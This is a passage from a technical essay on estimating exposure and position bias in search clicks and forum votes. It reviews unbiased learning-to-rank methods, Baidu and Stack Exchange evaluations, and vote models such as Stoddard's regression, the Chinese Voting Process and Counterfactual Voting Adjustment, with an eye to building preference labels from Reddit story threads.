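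Moderators can also randomize comment order or hide scores without doing both. PRAW lets them set "random" as a post's suggested order, which addresses position bias but leaves the scores visible. Since 2013 they have been able to hide comment scores for a fixed period, which reduces herding but doesn't change the order. Tausczik and Cupani compared 68 matched software and data science communities on Reddit and found that those with hidden scores tended to have more contributions, so hiding scores doesn't seem to discourage people from contributing. According to *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job*, the large forum r/AmItheAsshole informally tried contest mode on all new posts and found that the discussions improved.

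In contest mode, r/WritingPrompts readers would have to look through weak stories to find good ones, so the subreddit is unlikely to use it permanently. But using it on even a few hundred randomly chosen prompts would be useful. Their scores would yield labels almost free of position bias and herding, which a builder could use to check any correction applied to the rest of the archive.

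## Estimating exposure from clicks, and tests against known relevance

To turn votes into rates, a dataset builder needs to know how likely visitors are to look at each position. The same problem arises with clicks on search results, and researchers have found several ways to estimate these propensities from click logs. They can also test corrections based on the estimates, because search companies pay people to grade how well each result answers a query. These grades measure *relevance*, which corresponds to the quality of a story. If a correction works, a ranker (the program that orders the results) should agree better with the grades when trained on corrected clicks than on raw ones.

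### Showing one result in two positions

The most direct method is to move a result and see how its clicks change. Suppose users click a result 200 times in 1,000 showings at the top, and 50 times in 1,000 showings in fifth place. The result is equally relevant in both places, so its relevance cancels:

$$\frac{\text{click rate of } i \text{ in place } 5}{\text{click rate of } i \text{ in place } 1} = \frac{p_5 \, q_i}{p_1 \, q_i} = \frac{p_5}{p_1} = \frac{1}{4}$$

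This gives only the ratio of the two propensities, which is all that a comparison needs.

If an engine shuffled the whole list for some users, every position would hold equally relevant results on average, and click rates by position would be proportional to the propensities. But those users would get bad search results. Joachims and colleagues ran a milder experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with the one at a randomly chosen position among the first 21. To reduce noise, they blended the resulting ratios with the ordinary click rate at each position, and got propensities between 1 and about 0.12. The blending brings back some of the original problem, because results further down are usually less relevant and their ordinary click rates therefore understate how many people look at them. Underestimating small propensities is more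 harmful than overestimating them.

*Intervention harvesting* estimates the effect of position on clicks from past changes in where a result appeared. When a search engine tests two rankers side by side, some results appear in different positions for the same query, and a researcher can later compare their click rates in those positions. This doesn't disrupt users' results any further, but the reason for the move must be unrelated to relevance. If an engine moves a page up on the day it becomes newsworthy, the page gets more clicks partly because more people want to read it, and the comparison exaggerates the advantage of the higher position.

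### Fitting a click model to ordinary logs

A click model can estimate propensities without anyone deliberately moving results. The *position-based model* treats the probability of a click as the product *p*<sub>k</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub> from the first section. If we knew the relevance of every result, we could easily work out the propensities, and vice versa. *Expectation maximisation* (EM) therefore starts with guesses for both and alternately improves each using the other.

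Every click counts as both seen and relevant. For a user who doesn't click, the current guesses give the odds of each:

$$P(\text{seen} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq} \qquad\qquad P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}$$

Suppose the guesses are *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, and 30 of 100 users click. For each of the other 70, the chance that they saw the result is 37.5%, and the chance that it was relevant to them is 25%. The new estimate of *q* is (30 + 70 × 0.25)/100 = 0.475, and the new estimate of *p* is (30 + 70 × 0.375)/100 = 0.5625. In a real log, the update for *p* averages over every result in that position, and the update for *q* averages over every position in which that result appeared. The procedure repeats until the estimates converge.

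*Regression EM* predicts *q* from the text and other features of a result, so the estimate for a result with few showings can draw on data from similar results. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can replace EM. The software library *CLAX* (2025), which uses gradient descent, predicted clicks in a log from the search engine Yandex at least as well as an older library that uses EM.

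The *cascade model* assumes that users read from the top, click the first relevant result and leave. A result's exposure then depends on the results above it. If every result is relevant to half of users, all users see the first result, half see the second and a quarter see the third. Propensities don't need to be estimated, because a user has seen a result exactly when they clicked nothing above it. But the model rules out a second click. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13% of sessions on the Chinese search engine Baidu had two or more clicks, which is 28% of the sessions with any click. Later models relax this restriction. In the *user browsing model*, the chance of seeing a result depends on its position and its distance from the last click. The *dynamic Bayesian network* lets users return to the list after a disappointing click.

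*Dual learning* trains a ranker and a set of propensities together. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, noticed that the two problems mirror each other. The ranker's training weights each click by the inverse of its propensity, as in the previous section. The propensities' training weights each click by the inverse of the result's estimated relevance, because a click on a weak result in some position is good evidence that people look there. Ai and colleagues prove that the process finds the right answer under certain conditions, including a well-behaved (convex) training loss, which deep networks don't generally have. They also show what happens when the ranker is wrong:

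$$\frac{\hat{p}_1}{\hat{p}_k} = \frac{p_1}{p_k} \times \frac{q_1/q_k}{\hat{q}_1/\hat{q}_k}$$

The hats mark estimates, and the *q*s are the average relevance in each position. Any difference in relevance that the ranker misses is attributed to the propensities. Suppose people are four times as likely to look at the top position as at the fifth, and results at the top are twice as relevant. If the ranker's estimate of the relevance ratio is only 1.5, the estimated propensity ratio is 4 × 2/1.5 ≈ 5.3 instead of 4.

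### When exposure and relevance cannot be told apart

In the EM example, the procedure can't separate propensity from relevance if the log contains only that one result in that one position. Starting from 0.5 and 0.4, it settles at a propensity of about 0.59 and a relevance of about 0.51. Starting from 0.9 and 0.2, it settles at about 0.92 and 0.33. Both pairs predict 30 clicks in 100, as does any other pair whose product is 0.3. More data on the same result in the same position would only make the estimate of the product more precise.

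Statisticians call such a model *unidentified*. A result that appears in two positions lets us compare their propensities, as in the swap experiment. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) describes the general condition, which Chen and colleagues had proved in 2024. It can be pictured as a graph with a dot for each position and a line between any two positions that have shown the same result. If the lines connect all the dots, the logs determine every propensity up to a common factor. If results move within the top five and within the next five but never between them, the logs can't determine how the two groups' propensities compare.

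Position bias can also be estimated from similar results, rather than identical ones. If a ranker's relevance predictions change smoothly with the text, two nearly identical texts must have nearly the same relevance, so a difference in their clicks when they appear in different positions must come from position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke tested this on *two-tower models*. One part of such a model computes a number from the text, another computes a number from the position, and their sum determines the click probability. When the order of results never changed in their simulation, a model with a separate relevance for every result failed, while models that used features recovered the correct propensities.

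That simulation was close to ideal. With more features, two texts are less likely to match closely, and a deep network can give very different predictions for similar texts. Extra influences on visibility also multiply the comparisons the data must support. For example, five positions, three content types and two device types make 30 combinations, and the same lines have to connect them all.

A click model's good fit to the data is weak evidence that it has separated exposure from relevance correctly. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) shows that a click model converges on the true relevance only if no other values fit the data equally well, which is hard to check in practice. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) makes a similar point about classical click models.

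Ranking results by relevance, as any good engine tries to, creates a different difficulty. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*, argue that relevance confounds the propensity estimates because it affects both where a result appears and whether people click it. In their simulations, dual learning on clicks from a strong ranker greatly overestimated the propensities of the top positions. This makes the lower positions look less visible, relative to the top, than they are, so their clicks get too much weight.

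*Unidentified and Confounded?* shows that a strong ranker doesn't distort the estimates, however relevant its top results, if the model describes users correctly and the data identify it. Distortion arises when the model's errors correlate with position. For instance, an engine may rank partly by a site's reputation, which isn't among the new model's inputs. The top results then get more clicks than their text predicts, and the model attributes the extra clicks to position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke reproduced this by giving the production ranker 136 features and the new model only 100 of them. The distortion was just as strong when the simulated engine put its worst results first, so the cause is the fixed link between certain results and certain positions. Giving more weight to rarely seen combinations of result and position reduced the distortion, but only if the engine sometimes varied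 its order.

### Tests with simulated clicks

Most tests of these methods use real queries and relevance grades but simulated clicks. Joachims and colleagues took search results that people had graded from 0 to 4 and counted grades 3 and 4 as relevant. They trained a deliberately mediocre ranker on 1% of the grades and used it to order the results. Simulated users looked at position *k* with probability (1/*k*)<sup>η</sup>, which is 10% for the tenth position when η = 1. They clicked every relevant result they saw and 10% of the irrelevant ones, so about a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results. Joachims and colleagues then trained new rankers on these clicks and scored them against the grades for other queries.

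The ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved as the data grew. With inverse propensity weights, it kept improving and approached the performance of a ranker trained on all the grades. This matches the pattern in the first section, where extra votes reduce noise but not exposure bias. Raw clicks did better on small datasets, because the weights added more error from noise than they removed from bias. The advantage of weighting grew as mistaken clicks became more common, up to the highest level tested, where about 60% of clicks were on irrelevant results.

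Ai and colleagues ran a similar simulation, with viewing probabilities from an eye-tracking study. A simulated user who saw a result clicked it with a probability that ranged from 10% for the lowest relevance grade to 100% for the highest. Luo and colleagues reused this design but replaced the production ranker with the newest one at regular intervals, as a company would. The table gives each trained ranker's nDCG@10, which measures how close the order of the top ten results comes to the best possible order, where 1 is a perfect score.

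| Training data | Ai and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| Clicks, propensities from shuffled lists | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| Clicks, dual learning | 0.729 | 0.750 |
| Clicks, dual learning with Luo and colleagues' fix | – | 0.768 |
| Human grades | 0.740 | – |

In Ai and colleagues' test, dual learning closed about 70% of the gap between raw clicks and human grades, and shuffling closed about 60%. Dual learning did less well when the production ranker kept improving, achieving about 60% of the gain from shuffled lists. Luo and colleagues recovered the rest of that gain with a method that first learns how the production ranker scores results, then holds that part fixed while estimating the effect of position. The two columns come from different networks and training set-ups, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

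Joachims and colleagues tested the effect of wrong propensities, as did Ai and colleagues, who estimated propensities from shuffled lists with η = 1 and then changed η in the training clicks, as if users' habits had changed since the experiment. When the true bias was stronger than the estimate, the weights still beat raw clicks, but their advantage shrank as the gap widened. When the true bias was weaker, the outdated weights did worse than no correction. For example, if the true η is 0.5, a formula like the one Joachims and colleagues used gives the tenth position a propensity of 32%. Clicks there should count about three times as much as clicks at the top, but weights based on η = 1 count them ten times as much. Dual learning held up better because it estimates the propensities from the same clicks it corrects.

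These errors are mild compared with what could go wrong on a live site, because the simulated users still behaved as the correction's model assumes, even though the exponent was wrong. According to *Document Similarity Enhanced IPS Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), most earlier work in the field relied on fully or partly synthetic data.

Simulations can also make the methods look worse than they are. Some studies imitated a strong search engine by sorting results directly by their human grades. No ranker can predict those grades perfectly from the features, so the simulated engine used information that the model under test lacked. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke instead sorted results with a ranker trained on the grades, a strong engine hurt the methods' performance much less.

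### Tests with real clicks

The early tests on real users were encouraging but small. Joachims and colleagues trained two rankers on three weeks of clicks from the scientific search engine, one with propensity weights and one without. For each query, they merged the two rankers' results into a single list and counted whose results users clicked more. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102, a split unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.006). The test reflects users' own choices, but the setting was favourable because Joachims and colleagues had run a swap experiment on the same site.

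Ai and colleagues used 3.3 million sessions from a commercial search engine, where they could not shuffle results. Assessors graded the results for 100 separate test queries. The nDCG@10 was 0.358 with raw clicks, 0.365 with the user browsing model, 0.419 with the dynamic Bayesian network and 0.421 with dual learning. Dual learning had a larger lead over the dynamic Bayesian network, 0.582 to 0.521, on a measure that puts more emphasis on the first good result. To help the click models, they kept only result lists with at least ten sessions, so the test provides little evidence about rare queries.

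A much larger test became possible in 2022, when Zou and colleagues released a log of 1.2 billion Baidu sessions, along with expert grades for about 7,000 queries. In their own experiments, four standard corrections, including inverse propensity weighting and dual learning, did no better overall than raw clicks. But they took their propensities from a software toolbox instead of estimating them on Baidu data, and almost 20% of the documents were placeholders. A random ordering of the test results also scored higher than every method they compared.

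Hager, Deffayet and colleagues therefore redid the comparison. They removed the placeholders, tuned each method and trained on about 1.8 million sessions. They also estimated the propensities in four ways, using regression EM and three kinds of intervention harvesting. All four estimates strongly favoured the top of the page, so there was position bias to correct.

The next table gives the results for their best set of input features. Click error measures how badly a model predicts clicks that weren't in its training data, so lower is better. DCG@10 adds up the expert grades of the top ten results, with more weight on higher positions. A pointwise loss trains on each result separately, while the other two compare results within a list.

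| Training loss | Correction | Click error | DCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Pointwise | Regression EM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Pointwise | Inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Listwise | None | – | 7.84 |
| Listwise | Inverse propensity weighting | – | 7.89 |
| Listwise | Dual learning | – | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank | None | – | 8.23 |
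| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | – | 8.22 |

Predicting clicks better did not improve agreement with the experts. The two-tower model cut the click error by about 4%, but its gain in DCG@10 was not statistically significant. Inverse propensity weighting with a pointwise loss also predicted clicks better but ranked results significantly worse. Dual learning produced a significant improvement of 0.6%, while switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank, with no correction, produced an improvement 15 times as large. Pairwise debiasing made no difference, and Oosterhuis had already shown that its starting assumptions amount to treating clicks as unbiased.

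The corrections changed scores more when Hager and colleagues trained whole language models on the clicks, but often lowered them. With a listwise loss, the score was 8.48 for raw clicks, 7.80 for dual learning and 7.45 for inverse propensity weighting. The two-tower model scored 7.46, compared with 7.25 for the pointwise baseline. They trained only one model per method, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

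BM25, a decades-old formula that scores a document by how well its words match the query, reached 9.54 without any training on clicks. Every click-trained model scored well below that, even one that had BM25's scores among its inputs.

Later work on the same data has raised the scores somewhat. *RewardRank* (2025) reports 8.42 on this test for a method that learns from whether a list got any clicks, against 8.23 for LambdaRank and 7.88 for inverse propensity weighting with a listwise loss. Its score is the highest of the click-trained methods it compares, but more than a point below BM25.

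### Why simulations and real logs disagree

Part of the gap comes from what the tests measure. A model that includes position should predict clicks better than one that doesn't, because people click more at the top. It can do so even if its relevance estimates are no better. Lower click error therefore shows that the model has captured position bias, and this can happen while expert scores stay flat. A fairer test would be to predict clicks on shuffled lists, where position gives no clue to relevance.

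Clicks and grades may also measure different things. In a simulation, the grades generate the clicks, so a perfect correction must recover the grades. A real user may click a result that suits their location or their previous search, while an expert judges only the query and the document. If users and experts disagree, correcting for exposure will not make the clicks match the grades. The success of BM25 fits this explanation, but it could also come from differences between the training and test data. The click-trained models learned from the top ten results that Baidu had shown, while the experts graded documents drawn from the top 1,000. Word matching is good at weeding out documents that are clearly off topic, and the click-trained models had seen few of those. Only 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data.

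Confounding by relevance is another possible explanation, since Baidu's production ranker is strong. Hager and colleagues think it unlikely that the data failed to identify the propensities, because four methods gave similar answers. But all four methods could share the same error, because they all rely on where Baidu chose to place similar or identical results. Baidu didn't move results at random, and Hager and colleagues suspect that it moved them for unobserved reasons.

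The models of user behaviour may also be too simple. A team that won a competition on the Baidu data reported better rankings after accounting for each result's height on the screen and media type. Weighting cannot correct for some other kinds of behaviour. Oosterhuis proves that a correction that adjusts each click separately and averages the results can be unbiased only if click probability is a straight-line function of relevance. The trust-bias correction already covers every such function.

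One exception is a user who looks over the whole list and picks a single result, with probability proportional to its relevance. Suppose the other results have a total relevance of 0.5. A result with a relevance of 0.1 gets the click with probability 0.1/0.6, or 17%, and one with a relevance of 0.2 gets it with probability 0.2/0.7, or 29%. Doubling the relevance raises the clicks by only 71%, and this increase depends on the relevance of the other results, so a fixed weight for each position can't correct for it. A reader who upvotes only their favourite story in a thread behaves this way. This matters less for preference labels, because the better of two stories in the same thread still gets more votes if both are equally visible.

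### Estimating exposure for votes

The disagreement between clicks and experts matters less for a dataset of Reddit votes, where the aim is to predict the same audience's votes. The right benchmark there is contest-mode scores. The Baidu results rule out the easier check of testing how well a correction predicts scores on ordinary threads, since a model can do that by predicting visibility.

Votes are scarcer than clicks, which makes propensities harder to estimate. Baidu's users clicked about 8% of the results they were shown. Suppose 80% of visitors to a thread see the top story, 40% see the fifth, and 5% of those who see a story upvote it. The two positions then yield votes from 4% and 2% of visitors. To estimate the ratio of their propensities to within about 10%, Reddit would need to show the same story to 7,500 visitors in each position, which would bring in about 300 and 150 votes.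 The threads in the running example have at most 2,500 visitors, so even Reddit would have to pool votes from many threads. The simulations suggest that raw counts may do better than weighted ones when there is less data. *Document Similarity Enhanced IPS Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* gives the same warning about search engines with too few clicks.

Outsiders also lack the record of showings, with and without clicks, that click models need. Someone building a dataset from the r/WritingPrompts archive could reconstruct each story's final position by sorting on the scores, but that would be the worst case for separating the effect of position from quality, because each story would have a single position, determined by its votes. A model fitted to those positions could attribute every high score to visibility and estimate that all stories are equally good.

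Repeated snapshots of a live thread are more useful, because stories change places as votes arrive. A builder can compare a story's share of the thread's new votes before and after a move, much as in intervention harvesting. But stories move because of their votes, so one that climbs after a lucky run will tend to get fewer votes per view afterwards, which makes the higher position look less valuable than it is. The displayed score also changes with the position, so herding affects the comparison too.

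The cleanest cases are neighbouring stories with almost equal scores, where a single vote decides which one is on top. Their order is close to random, and their displayed scores are nearly the same. Each pair compares only two adjacent positions, so a builder has to multiply four ratios to compare the first position with the fifth. If each ratio has an independent error of 10%, the result has an error of about 20%.

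## Models of voting fitted to vote histories

Click models need a log of what the site showed each visitor. A vote history contains less, but it can still be enough to estimate quality and visibility together, because items change position on the page while their content stays the same. If a link gains ten votes an hour in third place and four an hour in tenth place, the difference must come from its position, age or displayed score, from the size of the audience, or from chance.

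### A regression for votes on links

Stoddard fitted a model of this kind to two weeks of ten-minute snapshots from Hacker News and five subreddits. It predicts the number of votes *V* that link *i* gains in interval *t* from four factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{it}] = q_i \times p_{k_i(t)} \times e^{\beta \, \text{age}_{it}} \times S_{it}^{\,\gamma}$$

Here *q* is the link's quality, *p*<sub>k</sub> is the relative visibility of its place and *S* is its displayed score. The actual count follows a Poisson distribution with this mean. If β is −0.1, a link gets about 10% fewer votes with each hour of age. If γ is 0.2, a link gets 58% more votes with a displayed score of 100 than with a score of 10.

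The fitting procedure looks for the values that make the observed votes most probable. For quality, it arrives at a familiar formula:

$$\hat{q}_i = \frac{\sum_t V_{it}}{\sum_t \hat{p}_{k_i(t)} \, e^{\hat\beta \, \text{age}_{it}} \, S_{it}^{\,\hat\gamma}}$$

This is total votes divided by total exposure, as in the section on weighting, but the model estimates the exposures from the votes and treats a high score's effect on voting as extra exposure. For Reddit, Stoddard fits upvotes and downvotes together, then multiplies each link's rate by its share of upvotes minus its share of downvotes.

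Nobody knows the true quality of links on Reddit or Hacker News, so Stoddard checked the method on MusicLab, where the random-order group provides a benchmark for each song. Stoddard fitted the model to the eight worlds that ranked songs by downloads and displayed the counts, and used it to predict how often people in the random-order group would download each song. The predictions were too low by roughly the same factor for every song, but otherwise matched the real downloads closely. This may be because Stoddard removed the term for displayed counts, which treats a song with no displayed count as if its count were zero. An error by a common factor cancels when we compare two texts.

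The problem was easier in MusicLab than on a live site, though, because each song had eight independent histories and by chance ranked high in some and low in others. A Reddit link has only one history, and if it stayed near the top, that was probably partly because readers liked it.

The next table shows how well the model predicted votes in observations that Stoddard left out of the fitting. The first three columns of figures give *R*², the share of the variation in votes that the model explains. The last column gives the rank correlation between links' estimated quality and their scores.

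| Site | Link and position | Plus age | Plus age and score | Quality and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| r/pics | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| r/news | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| r/worldnews | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The age term, which Stoddard credits with most of the improvement, accounts for most of it only on Hacker News. In all five subreddits, the displayed score added more, and in two of them the age term alone made the predictions worse.

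An *R*² of 0.52 to 0.65 is respectable for counts that are often close to zero. But the model can't predict votes for a link whose quality it hasn't estimated, so the held-out observations came from links that were also in the fitting data. The test therefore shows that the model can fill gaps in the histories of those links. As with the click predictions on Baidu, a good fit doesn't show that the model has divided the votes correctly between quality and visibility. The votes also varied more than a Poisson model allows, so Poisson error margins would be too narrow.

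### Why position and displayed score are hard to separate

The full model produced absurd position estimates for r/news and r/pics, implying that links in places 200 to 300 got more views than links in the top 50. The score term seemed to have absorbed the advantage of the top places, and Stoddard dropped the term for both subreddits.

Reddit's ranking formula makes this confusion likely. A link's "hot" score is the base-10 logarithm of its score, minus its age in hours divided by 12.5. If the link in place *k* always has a hot score of about *h*<sub>k</sub>, then

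$$\log_{10} S = h_k + \frac{\text{age}}{12.5}$$

and a link's place and age already determine its score. The model then has three terms but only two independent pieces of information.

Suppose that, among links of the same age, the one in fifth place has ten times the score of the one in fiftieth, and that a link gets four times as many votes in fifth place as it would in fiftieth. One explanation is that four times as many people see fifth place and the displayed score has no effect (γ = 0). Another is that the two places are equally visible and the score accounts for the whole difference (γ = 0.6, because 10<sup>0.6</sup> is about 4). A third is that γ is 0.9, which multiplies votes by about eight, but fiftieth place is twice as visible as fifth. All three predict the same votes, and the third resembles what happened on r/news and r/pics. Only changes in the competing links can help tell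 these explanations apart, because they put links with the same score and age in different places at different times.

All three explanations give fifth place the same total advantage, so they lead to the same estimate of a link's quality for use in preference labels. How that advantage is split matters for estimating how many people saw a link, or for predicting what would happen if the site hid its scores but kept its order.

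In practice the relationship between score, place and age is never exact, so errors in γ can bias the quality estimates. If γ is 0.1 too high and the other terms don't compensate, the estimated quality of a link that displayed 400 points for most of its life will be about 20% too low relative to that of a link that displayed 40.

On Stack Exchange, score and position are tied even more tightly, so Dev and colleagues used instrumental variables. Hogg and Lerman avoided the problem by estimating visibility from their random-order group before they measured the effect of displayed counts. They note that models fitted to live sites, including Stoddard's, find correlations and don't test causes directly, although such models have the advantages of scale and normal user behavior. Reddit could copy the two-step approach by estimating visibility from threads in contest mode.

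Pooling many story threads weakens the correlation between score and position, because a story with 40 points may be first in a quiet thread and fifth in a busy one. The model would then also need a measure of each thread's traffic. Without it, the estimated effect of fifth place would include the effect of a large audience.

### How closely scores follow estimated quality

The rank correlations between estimated quality and score range from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. If we again convert them with a formula for normally distributed quantities, the higher-scoring link is better in roughly 69% to 80% of randomly chosen pairs. The figure for r/pics is 72%, close to the 68% for images in GuessTheKarma, although that game used a different selection of pairs.

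Stoddard had expected a weaker relationship between popularity and quality. Links of similar quality often ended with very different scores, but few mediocre links became top hits and few excellent ones finished near the bottom. The abstract of the published version, *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, calls popularity "a relatively strong reflection" of quality.

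The correlations probably overstate how well scores reflect quality, because a link's score and its estimated quality come from the same votes. A lucky burst of upvotes raises both. The median Reddit link in the data had 38 votes, so chance alone would cause an error of about 16% in its estimated quality, even if every exposure were known exactly.

The correlations also suggest that the model missed some exposure. In every subreddit, estimated quality correlated more strongly with estimated views (0.70 to 0.81) than with the score. The reverse should be true, since a score should reflect both views and quality. On Hacker News the correlation with views was lower, as expected, at 0.49. Stoddard ignored observations from roughly the top five places in each subreddit (the top 15 in r/pics) because links there may also have appeared on Reddit's main front page. Votes from those places count towards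 a link's score but not towards its estimated views, which may explain the pattern.

The results also leave out links that almost nobody noticed. Users submitted about 5,000 links to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Stoddard needed at least five observations of each link, so the analysis excludes most of the rest. Stoddard acknowledges that the strong relationship holds only among links that got a reasonable amount of attention, and that some of the discarded links were probably good.

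Data on reposts support that suspicion. Stoddard looked at YouTube videos posted to r/videos in 2012 that eventually reached the top 10% of the forum's posts. Among those with more than a million YouTube views, only 59% succeeded on their first submission, and the other 41% had already failed at least once. The model can't correct for this neglect when a submission has no votes, because its estimate is then zero, but a dataset builder can use it to identify neglected stories and leave them out.

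### The Chinese Voting Process

Stoddard's model uses the number of votes in each interval but not their order. *Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) treats each vote separately and gives more weight to votes that go against earlier ones. Its model is called the Chinese Voting Process (CVP), after the Chinese restaurant process, a probability model in which new customers tend to join the fullest tables.

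The CVP has two stages. First, a user either writes a new text or chooses an existing one to vote on. The chance of choosing the text in place *k* is proportional to 1/(1 + *k*)<sup>τ</sup>, so a larger τ means that users stay closer to the top. The user then votes up or down, and the probability of an upvote is

$$P(\text{up}) = \sigma(q_i + \lambda r + \mu s + \nu u)$$

where *r* and *s* are the shares of upvotes and downvotes so far, and *u* is the text's length relative to its competitors. The text's quality *q* no longer means the rate at which viewers upvote. It describes how likely a vote is to be an upvote, once someone has decided to vote.

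A worked example shows the effect of order. Two answers each get three upvotes and three downvotes, so both have a score of zero. The first gets all its upvotes before any downvotes, and the second gets them alternately. Lee and colleagues fit the model with a penalty that keeps its numbers small, and the best estimate of quality then satisfies

$$\hat{q}_i = \sum_t (v_t - P_t)$$

where *v*<sub>t</sub> is 1 for an upvote and 0 for a downvote, and *P*<sub>t</sub> is the upvote probability that the fitted model assigns to that vote. In other words, quality is the sum of the surprises. After three upvotes the first answer stands at 0.57, and the first downvote cuts it to 0.24, because it contradicts a unanimous record. After all six votes the first answer has a quality of −0.175 and the second −0.166. The difference is small, but it goes in the intended direction.

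Lee and colleagues fitted the CVP to 82 Stack Exchange forums and to reviews of 363 Amazon products. For roughly the first 50 steps in each history, it gave a typical probability of 14% to what the next user actually did, compared with 13% for a baseline that chose texts by their number of votes. After that, the two did equally well. When predicting whether a vote would be up or down, the full model gave the actual vote a typical probability of 91%, compared with 90% for a version that used only the answers' quality. Most votes were upvotes, so their direction was easy to predict.

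They checked the quality estimates against the sentiment of the comments users left below each text. Averaged over the communities, comment sentiment followed the quality ranking about twice as closely as it followed the site's own ranking. However, each point in their Stack Overflow analysis averages about 1,000 answers, which hides errors in the estimates for individual answers, and preference labels depend on those estimates.

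The CVP also has an important gap for our purpose. Its formula for quality leaves out position, even though position affects which text a user picks. Three upvotes at the bottom of the list therefore count the same as three at the top.

### Counterfactual Voting Adjustment

*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, from 2025, fills this gap by adding position to the vote formula:

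$$P(\text{up}) = \sigma\!\left(q_i + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+k}\right)$$

*R* summarises the earlier votes as a share of upvotes, *L* is the text's relative length and *k* is its position at the time of the vote. After fitting, the method (CVA) estimates how each text would have done under other conditions. It averages the text's predicted chance of an upvote over the positions and voting records found across the site, using the same mix for every text.

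The paper illustrates the position term with two answers to one question. Each gets three upvotes, but answer A is always listed first and answer B always second. CVA gives A a quality of 0.466 and B a quality of 0.486. It leaves out each answer's first vote and applies the sum-of-surprises formula to the other two. The fitted model gives an upvote a probability of about 77% in first place and 76% in second, so each of B's upvotes is slightly more surprising.

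The adjustment is small compared with the effect of an extra vote. If A had four upvotes instead of three, the same equations would give roughly 0.60 for A and 0.47 for B. A would then lead by about 0.13, roughly six times the lead B got from its position.

Greater exposure produces extra votes, and each upvote adds a little to a story's estimated quality. In the example from the first section, story A has 40 upvotes, B has 30, and neither has downvotes, so A starts ahead. B can overtake A only if upvotes make up a sufficiently smaller share of all votes in lower positions, which would make B's upvotes more surprising. The calculation doesn't use the fact that twice as many people saw A. Reddit's "best" formula has the same weakness when a story has no downvotes.

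This follows from the CVA paper's stated assumption that a user who chooses a text reads it and votes on it. Stack Exchange doesn't record people who read an answer without voting, so the model leaves them out. Stoddard's model is the only one of the three that estimates something close to upvotes per viewer.

CVA also assumes that, apart from length, nothing affects both a text's current standing and its next vote. But quality affects both, because a good answer wins early votes and a high position, and later voters like it for the same reasons. The paper lists this among its limitations. Giving each answer its own *q* partly corrects for quality, but the model must then learn the effects of position and earlier votes largely from answers whose position or vote count changed. If an answer was always in first place, there is little evidence of how it would have done in fifth.

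### Tests on Stack Exchange

The CVA paper compares three rankings of the answers to each question: by upvotes minus downvotes, by the CVP and by CVA. It scores them with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of zero is as good as guessing, and (1 + τ)/2 gives the share of correct pairs if there are no ties. These are the results for the site about politics, with the shares of correct pairs in brackets:

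| Yardstick | Vote difference | CVP | CVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quality | 0.38 (69%) | 0.48 (74%) | 0.49 (74%) |
| Sentiment of comments | 0.03 (51%) | 0.15 (57%) | 0.17 (59%) |
| Helpfulness according to GPT-4o | 0.08 (54%) | 0.21 (61%) | 0.26 (63%) |

The first row uses simulated data, so the true qualities are known. But the simulation also generated the votes from CVA's own formula, using coefficients learned from the real site. The result shows that the fitting procedure can recover qualities when people vote exactly as the model assumes. Even then, CVA gets a quarter of the pairs wrong and barely improves on the CVP.

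The other two rows use real votes, so they need a substitute for the truth. Neither substitute is independent of the voting. People who comment on an answer have usually seen its score and its place on the page, so herding can affect comments too. The substitutes also aren't independent of each other, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced both ratings in response to a single prompt, which included the comments and an instruction to consider them when judging helpfulness.

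The gains are hard to interpret because the baseline, the vote difference, also depends heavily on how many people voted, while both models estimate how likely a vote is to be an upvote. Some of the improvement could therefore come from using the proportion of upvotes, without any correction for position or herding. The paper doesn't include a ranking by upvote share or by Reddit's "best" formula, which would have tested this. Comment sentiment may favour such a ranking, since answers that draw downvotes probably draw critical comments as well.

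Politics was also the most favourable of the eight sites that the paper reports in detail, at least by GPT-4o's ratings. On the other seven, CVA's τ was between 0.15 and 0.20, which means agreement on 57% to 60% of pairs. These low figures could mean that votes are a weak indicator of quality, that the measures used for comparison are noisy, or that CVA corrects only a small part of the bias, and we can't determine which from the data.

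CVA beat both rivals in 74% to 78% of the 120 largest communities, depending on the benchmark and the measure of fit. That consistency is the best evidence in its favour, because a lucky result on one site couldn't produce it. By τ, though, the plain vote difference did at least as well in about a fifth of the communities, including codegolf.meta, where users discuss the rules of a programming-puzzle site. According to the paper's text, CVA had the highest correlation with comment sentiment in all eight featured communities, but the results table lists a τ of 0.166 for the vote difference and 0.107 for CVA on codegolf.meta, which is one of the eight.

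### Whether Reddit stories have the necessary history

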